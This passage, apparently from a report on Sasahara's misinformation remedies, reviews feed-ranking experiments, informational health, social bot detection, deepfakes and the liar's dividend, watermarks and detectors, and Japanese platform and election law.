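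Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments on Facebook. In one, they removed reshared posts from users' feeds, which is roughly what setting p to zero does in Sasahara's model. People saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events, but they did not become less polarised. In the other, they replaced Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one. This also had no detectable effect on polarisation, and it showed people more untrustworthy content. Filippo Menczer, who worked with Sasahara on the echo chamber model, and other researchers later pointed out that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study. The ordinary feed used for comparison therefore contained less misinformation than usual.

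All of these experiments changed some people's feeds while the rest of the network stayed the same. Sasahara's remedy is meant to work on the whole network over years. The experiments therefore cannot rule out that it would work, but they make a large, quick effect unlikely.

Two newer experiments on X found that feeds can affect political attitudes after all. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension, which did not need the platform's permission, to rerank the feeds of about 1,250 Americans for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Moving hostile or antidemocratic posts down the feed made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up had the opposite effect. The researchers changed how much hostility people saw but not their connections. The effect was small, but the reranking lasted only ten days.

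In the other, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on made people's views on several issues more conservative, but switching it off did not move them back, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists whom they kept following afterwards.

This also affects how to read the 2015 study by Facebook's researchers, which found that friends did more than the ranking algorithm to filter out opposing news. In 2023 a member of the ministry's study group asked Sasahara whether those friends were independent of the algorithm. Sasahara said they were not, because people choose from what the site shows them. The experiment on X supports both that answer and Sasahara's interest in recommendations. If an algorithm can lead people to follow partisan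 activists, a different one could presumably lead them to follow other people.

Hiding like counts, the other half of Polyphony's design, has done less well in simulation. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg (2025) filled an artificial network with users run by language models. Echo chambers formed even without a ranking algorithm. They then tested six popular reforms, including hiding measures of popularity and showing more posts from the other side. The reforms brought modest improvements, and some made other problems worse. Simulated users may not respond to popularity as people do, so this evidence is weaker than that from the field experiments.

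Most of this research is American, and Japan may have less of the problem. Daisuke Tsuji of Osaka University spoke after Sasahara at the 2023 meeting and presented a 2019 survey of a random national sample. Time spent online polarised almost none of the attitudes he examined, including those on same-sex marriage, nuclear power and revising the constitution. The main exception was opinion of Prime Minister Shinzo Abe and his government, on which only internet use on a computer had a clear effect. Only 4.5% of respondents posted on Twitter every day, so maps of retweets are weak evidence about the country as a whole.

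Tsuji found that internet use strengthened the belief that some foreign residents make excessive demands in the name of equality. False claims about the privileges of Korean residents have long circulated online. Because internet use shifted opinion in one direction rather than splitting people into two camps, introducing the two sides to each other may not be the right remedy.

### Informational health

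Another Japanese proposal tries to help people choose what they read, without changing their connections. In *Informational Health Toward the Reduction of Risks in the Information Space*, Toriumi and Yamamoto (2024) compare information with food. People eat vegetables they don't particularly like because they know the effects of a poor diet, and they can check labels to see what they are eating. Toriumi, a computational social scientist at the University of Tokyo, and Yamamoto, a legal scholar at Keio University, propose doing something similar for news and social media by teaching people how the information environment works, labelling content with facts about its nature and source, and offering check-ups on people's informational health. Someone might learn from a check-up that nine-tenths of their news last month came from two like-minded channels.

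The teaching is very close to Sasahara's literacy course, because it covers the attention economy, filter bubbles and echo chambers as well as how to check a claim. The proposals differ mainly in how they treat choice. Polyphony's nudge relies on people taking up a suggestion without much thought, and in his 2023 slides Sasahara even proposes using cognitive biases to encourage new connections. Toriumi and Yamamoto want people to choose deliberately, which respects users more but requires more effort from them, and they insist that nobody should impose a definition of health from outside.

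Toriumi and Yamamoto also better explain why the present arrangement lasts. Users get free content they enjoy, platforms get attention they can sell, and neither side gains by changing on its own, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. A large platform that adopted Polyphony's design might lose users to a rival with like counts and livelier arguments, and Sasahara's networking principle gives it no reason to take that risk. Informational health depends on people wanting a balanced information diet enough to change what is profitable for platforms.

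The comparison with food is weakest on the science, because nutritionists know what a lack of vitamin C does, while Toriumi and Yamamoto admit that nobody yet knows which labels would affect informational health, or how. The Facebook experiment with like-minded sources is discouraging, since three months of a more balanced feed did not change people's beliefs. The idea has still influenced engineers such as Takiguchi, Mine and Arakawa (2025), who cite it as a reason to build news recommenders that offer readers a wider range of topics.

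At the 2023 meeting, a member of the study group asked whether platforms could show users where they stood in relation to everyone else, an idea very like the check-up. Sasahara thought this might be a useful starting point, and perhaps better than doing nothing, but doubted that it would have much effect on the most committed users, because they would not look.

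## Bots, synthetic content and regulation in Japan

Courses, fact-checks and redesigned feeds all depend on what users choose to read. Sasahara's other remedies depend less on users, because a platform can suspend a bot, label a synthetic image or obey a law whether or not its users are interested.

### Suspending bots

Sasahara's 2019 case for suspending bots rested on two studies from 2018. Massimo Stella and colleagues mapped who contacted whom on Twitter around Catalonia's 2017 independence referendum. They found that bots aimed their messages at hubs, the few accounts with very many connections. A bot with forty followers can reach a television presenter's whole audience if the presenter repeats its message. Chengcheng Shao and colleagues estimated how much less fake news would have spread without certain accounts. Removing hubs helped most, and removing bots came second. But hubs are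 mostly genuine users, and Sasahara said, according to the ministry's minutes, that nobody should remove those.

Shao's estimate assumes that everyone else's behavior stays the same. Bot operators can quickly open new accounts, so the real gain could be smaller.

In his slides, Sasahara also proposed that platforms suppress fakes that follow a pattern. Kentaro Inui of Tohoku University, who spoke just before him, gave a reason for caution. Inui's group had built a program that found news stories Twitter users doubted and ranked them by how much they needed checking. During the 2018 election for governor of Okinawa, fact-checkers received 94 dubious claims, 69 of them through this system. About half of such claims proved to be accurate or mostly accurate, so a platform that automatically suppressed them all would have hidden many true ones. Language models are far better at this work now,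 but the evidence that settles a claim may still be in paper records at the prefectural office.

In *Characterizing the roles of bots on Twitter during the COVID-19 infodemic*, Xu and Sasahara (2021) studied what bots did early in the pandemic. According to Sasahara's grant report, they first sorted accounts by the sites they linked to, using journalists' lists of reliable sites, such as the BBC, and unreliable ones, such as Infowars. They then used Botometer, which scores how much an account behaves like a bot, to separate people who shared unreliable sites from bots that did the same.

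The researchers followed posts about the World Health Organization, Donald Trump, and conspiracy theories about Bill Gates and 5G networks. Many bots that spread unreliable information clustered around Trump's account, well apart from the users around Joe Biden and Hillary Clinton. Twitter had been tightening its spam rules and suspending accounts since 2016, but some bots escaped suspension and kept posting links to unreliable sites.

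Xu and Sasahara concluded that human users may have had more influence than bots on what spread, though the bots' effect was too large to ignore. This is probably because people listen to prominent humans, which is also why bots in Catalonia targeted hubs. Xu and Sasahara cite research by Scott Brennen and colleagues, who found that misinformation from politicians, celebrities and other public figures drew 69% of the engagement on social media. Suspending every bot would not remove those posts.

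Removing bots would also remove some accounts that oppose misinformation. Xu and Sasahara's later work on QAnon found many bots among both the theory's opponents and its believers, according to Sasahara's 2024 comment.

The most recent of these studies, *Social media warfare* (Xu, Sasahara and colleagues, 2025), covers English, Japanese and German. It analysed more than 20 million tweets and a million Reddit comments about the Russo-Ukrainian war. Bots were mainly on Twitter, while Reddit's users were mostly human. English posts also helped to predict how large and deep chains of reposts in Japanese and German would become. This relationship, known as Granger causality, does not establish that the English posts caused the others. A missile strike might set off English posts within an hour and Japanese ones within three, with no influence between them. Japanese fact-checkers could still use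 the pattern, because a rumour that is growing in English may soon appear in Japanese.

### Recognising a bot

All of these findings depend on telling bots from people. *Machine Learning-based Automatic Annotation and Detection of COVID-19 Fake News* (2022) illustrates how unstable the labels are. Of 69,665 accounts in the summer of 2021, 5,315 had a bot score of at least 0.5 and so counted as bots. A year later, 1,941 of those, more than a third, scored as human. The researchers concluded that bots are most active during misinformation campaigns and behave more like people at other times. They may be right, but a person's account near the threshold could also be relabeled from bot to human after a small change in score, such as from 0.52 to 0.48.

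Language models make bots harder to detect because they can word every post differently and reply to people who argue, while a crude bot posts the same sentence hundreds of times. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, Sasahara's co-author on the echo chamber model, described 1,140 Twitter accounts that seemed to be posting text from ChatGPT. Tools for recognising machine-written text could not tell these accounts from human ones. The coordination between the accounts was easier to see because they kept replying to and reposting one another.

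Sasahara's group was working on a similar idea before ChatGPT existed. The Institute of Science Tokyo's list of Sasahara's talks includes one from 2018 on detecting bots through features that do not depend on language. Such features should be more reliable now than features of the text. In 2026, a bot score for a single account deserves little trust, and evidence that a thousand accounts are acting together is somewhat stronger. Even with that evidence, a platform has to avoid suspending real people who coordinate their posts, such as fans of a pop group who agree to post at the same time.

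### Deepfakes and the liar's dividend

Sasahara's 2023 book on deepfakes is subtitled "The destruction and creation that AI technology brings". The publisher's summary, in the National Diet Library's catalogue, mentions both fabricated speeches by politicians and beautiful illustrations that AI can produce in any quantity. Because the same technology produces both, banning it would stop illustrators as well as forgers. The countermeasures in the 2024 comment, which cites the book, include authenticity technology and detection.

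One way deepfakes do harm is that people believe them. According to the Japan Fact-check Center's newsletter *SNS上で広がる詐欺、自衛しかない？* (2026), a synthetic video of Trump swinging a bat in his office after the American midterm elections of November 2026 had more than 11.5 million views within days, and some viewers thought it was real.

It is less clear that such videos change elections. Daisuke Furuta, the Center's editor-in-chief, reviewed the US midterms in a personal newsletter, *AI汚泥の氾濫は米中間選挙を動かしたのか* (2026). Researchers at Wesleyan University had counted 289 political advertisements that used AI. These cost over 187 million dollars, compared with less than 50,000 dollars in the whole 2024 campaign. Republican candidates and groups paid for more than 90% of this, but their party lost both houses of Congress. In Maine, a fake video appeared to show the Democratic Senate candidate threatening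 campaign staff, but the candidate won by more than seven points. Furuta concluded that the effect on results was limited. That is reasonable, though a party can gain votes from its advertisements and still lose.

The other harm is the liar's dividend, the benefit a liar gains by claiming that a genuine recording is synthetic. The liar doesn't have to make a deepfake, but the claim becomes more believable as the public sees more of them, so the dividend could grow even if nobody falls for the fakes.

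Some Japanese evidence points in this direction. For *生成AI時代における偽誤情報流通と認知特性の解明に関する研究・調査* (2026), Yuya Shibuya's team at the University of Tokyo collected 3.36 million X posts from October and November 2025 that contained keywords related to false information. Many of the posts that spread false information tried to discredit a source rather than dispute a fact. The researchers feared that this makes people more likely to reject correct information too. They did not measure whether anyone had escaped blame by calling real evidence fake, so the size of this "liar's dividend" in Japan remains unknown.

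### Watermarks, detectors and labels

SynthID is a watermark from Google DeepMind. It adds an invisible pattern to images that an AI tool makes or edits, and a detector can identify that pattern. Google says the pattern survives cropping, filters and compression. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would use SynthID too, and in October Google opened the detector to everyone. The detector recognises images from the tools of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao.

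Furuta describes a dispute in which people used SynthID's detector. On the night of the midterms, Olivia Reingold, a reporter for The Free Press, posted a photograph of a woman's feet at a Democratic gathering in Michigan. A fashion writer noticed that the Chanel bag did not match any real model. The detector indicated that someone had made or edited the picture with OpenAI's tools. Reingold replied that ChatGPT had only brightened and sharpened it. Craig Silverman of the newsletter Indicator then compared the picture with the original and found that ChatGPT had also distorted it. The detector had correctly identified the use of OpenAI's tools, but its result could not show whether the woman had been at the gathering.

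Watermarks also cannot expose fakes made with tools that do not add them, so other detectors look for traces of AI in the image itself. The company Pangram reports 99.96% accuracy for its detector on 1,200 AI-generated images, though heavy cropping can mislead it. That figure covers only fakes, but how often a detector flags genuine photographs matters just as much for the liar's dividend. Suppose a tool catches 99% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine pictures. Among 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are fake, it will flag 99 fakes and 99 genuine ones, so half of its flags will be false, and each false flag could help someone deny a real picture.

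Authenticity technology can also document a photograph's origin. A camera can attach a signed record when it takes the picture, and editing software can add each change to that record. This is closer to what Sasahara asked for. But a screenshot doesn't keep the record, most existing photographs never had one, and a photograph of a staged scene can still carry a valid signature. If people come to expect signatures, they may also start to distrust witnesses whose phones are too old to add them.

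Shibuya's team showed videos to 5,443 people in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and India to compare a strong warning message with the discreet "made with AI" label that platforms now prefer. The researchers measured how accurate participants thought the videos were and how unsure they felt. The discreet label did little to make people more wary. Shibuya's team concluded that such labels are not enough to stop people accepting false information, and called for teaching about cognitive biases alongside the technology, much as Sasahara does.

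Sasahara has mostly studied these technologies as part of larger projects. From December 2020 to March 2026, he was a co-investigator on a project to build "social information infrastructure" against infodemics. Since October 2025 he has led "Trust-Oriented Social AI Design for Overcoming an Uncertain Society", which the Japan Science and Technology Agency will fund until March 2031. Its title suggests a move from spotting fakes to helping people decide what to trust. Researchmap lists another project that runs until March 2027. His group has also presented experiments on why people share AI-generated content and on whether teaching changes how they share deepfakes. The deepfake experiments test his literacy proposal more directly than the rewriting experiment did.

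### What Japanese law requires

In 2019 Sasahara left enforcement to platforms, and he added updated laws to his list of remedies only in 2024. In his 2024 comment, his ideal is still a free market of ideas, in which people argue openly and better claims win. He writes that the remedies together should protect free expression and democratic debate, but he does not back any particular law, duty or penalty.

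Japan already punishes some falsehoods. Eijiro Mizutani, a scholar of constitutional and media law who spoke at the same Keio symposium, lists these offences in *偽情報にどう向き合うか* (2024), including defamation, obstructing a business by deception and publishing falsehoods about an election candidate. Impersonating someone may also infringe their rights over their own image. Narihara, the legal scholar who addressed the ministry alongside Sasahara in 2019, thought existing law could deal with more in Japan than in the United States.

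Two newer laws address misinformation only in limited ways. The Information Distribution Platform Act, in force since April 2025, requires the largest platforms to take removal requests from people whose rights a post infringes, reply within about a week and publish their rules on removal. It does not require them to remove false claims that infringe nobody's rights, such as a false claim about vaccines. The AI Promotion Act, in full effect since September 2025, lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but it contains no penalties.

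In July 2026, parliament amended election law to require people to label images and videos that they have made or altered with AI when they post them. The requirement takes effect on 1 March 2027, in time for that spring's local elections. The communications ministry has also drafted guidelines recommending that social networks detect AI-generated images and videos and attach warnings to them. It took public comments on the draft until 24 November 2026.

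Furuta supports stronger rules but sees gaps in this law. It exempts minor alterations, and Reingold's photograph shows how hard it is to decide which alterations are minor. Platforms will also need a quick way to withdraw a warning from a genuine picture, or a detector's mistake could harm a candidate for several days of a short campaign. Shibuya's experiment suggests that many voters will take little notice if platforms choose a small, discreet label.

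A rule about AI also does not cover fakes made without it. In 2019 Narihara told the ministry about a video of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. News reports had first called it a deepfake, but someone had only slowed it down. The labelling rule would not cover the clipped quotation from Prime Minister Takaichi for the same reason.

Fake advertisements are a different matter because platforms are paid to carry them. The businessman Yusaku Maezawa sued Meta for carrying investment scams that used his identity, and lost in November 2026. According to the Japan Fact-check Center's newsletter, the court held that Meta had merely provided a platform, and took into account that the company reviews advertisements and suspends some. The Center concluded that unless platforms do more, users will have to protect themselves, which again means relying on literacy.

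### Rules for platforms or rules for speech

Mizutani explains why Japan does not simply ban false information. The Supreme Court has held that people who make a false claim are not guilty of criminal defamation if they had solid grounds for believing it. Without protection like this, a reporter with good but incomplete evidence of a bribe might stay silent, and a government could prosecute its critics over small errors. Mizutani adds that false claims can be useful in a debate because people test and correct them.

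Falsehoods that do harm but break no law, such as bad medical advice, are the hard cases. In September 2024 an expert panel at the communications ministry divided false information into three classes: information that infringes someone's rights, information that breaks administrative rules, and information that is legal but seriously harmful. For the third class, the panel rejected the idea of the government requesting removal and preferred to have platforms assess in advance how their services might affect society, then reduce the harm, for example by changing how they recommend posts.

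Mizutani wants the state to stay out of decisions about individual posts as far as possible and to make platforms explain how they reach them. The scale of moderation supports this approach. TikTok removed about 167 million videos in the first three months of 2024, and by its own percentages roughly 1.2 million of those were misinformation. No court could review them one by one, but an outside body could check a sample and publish the error rate. Mizutani also wants platforms to pay news publishers fairly and to give reliable sources more prominence, so that readers can find good material after misinformation is removed.

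This kind of law probably fits Sasahara's conditions best, since it addresses platform design and leaves users free to speak. It could also require the research access that Sasahara's field depends on. Its weakness is that a company can publish an honest assessment of its risks and keep profiting from them unless someone can compel it to change.

Hiroyuki Fujishiro of Hosei University objects to treating all false information as one problem. In slides for the ministry, *偽・誤情報とフェイクニュース対策の方向性* (2024), Fujishiro argues that the Japanese debate has confused fake news with false information in general, and that news, other content and advertising need separate systems:

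| Kind of material | Example | Who checks | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | An invented article laid out like a newspaper report | An independent body that assesses how publishers and news platforms work, without fact-checking their stories | News platforms accept responsibility as publishers |
| Other content | A false call for rescue after an earthquake | Fact-checking organisations | Platforms explain their moderation, on a voluntary basis |
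| Advertising | An investment scam that uses a celebrity's face | Advertising industry bodies | Stricter review, perhaps before publication, and action on bank accounts and card payments |

The objection applies to Sasahara, whose loose use of "fake news" covers all three rows. It also makes the legal remedy easier to design. Checking paid advertisements before publication threatens free speech much less than having the state inspect every post, which would be censorship, and the platform already has a contract with the advertiser. Voluntary schemes have not been enough. Fujishiro points out that Facebook and X both held a Japanese certificate for the quality of their advertising business while the fake advertisements were spreading.
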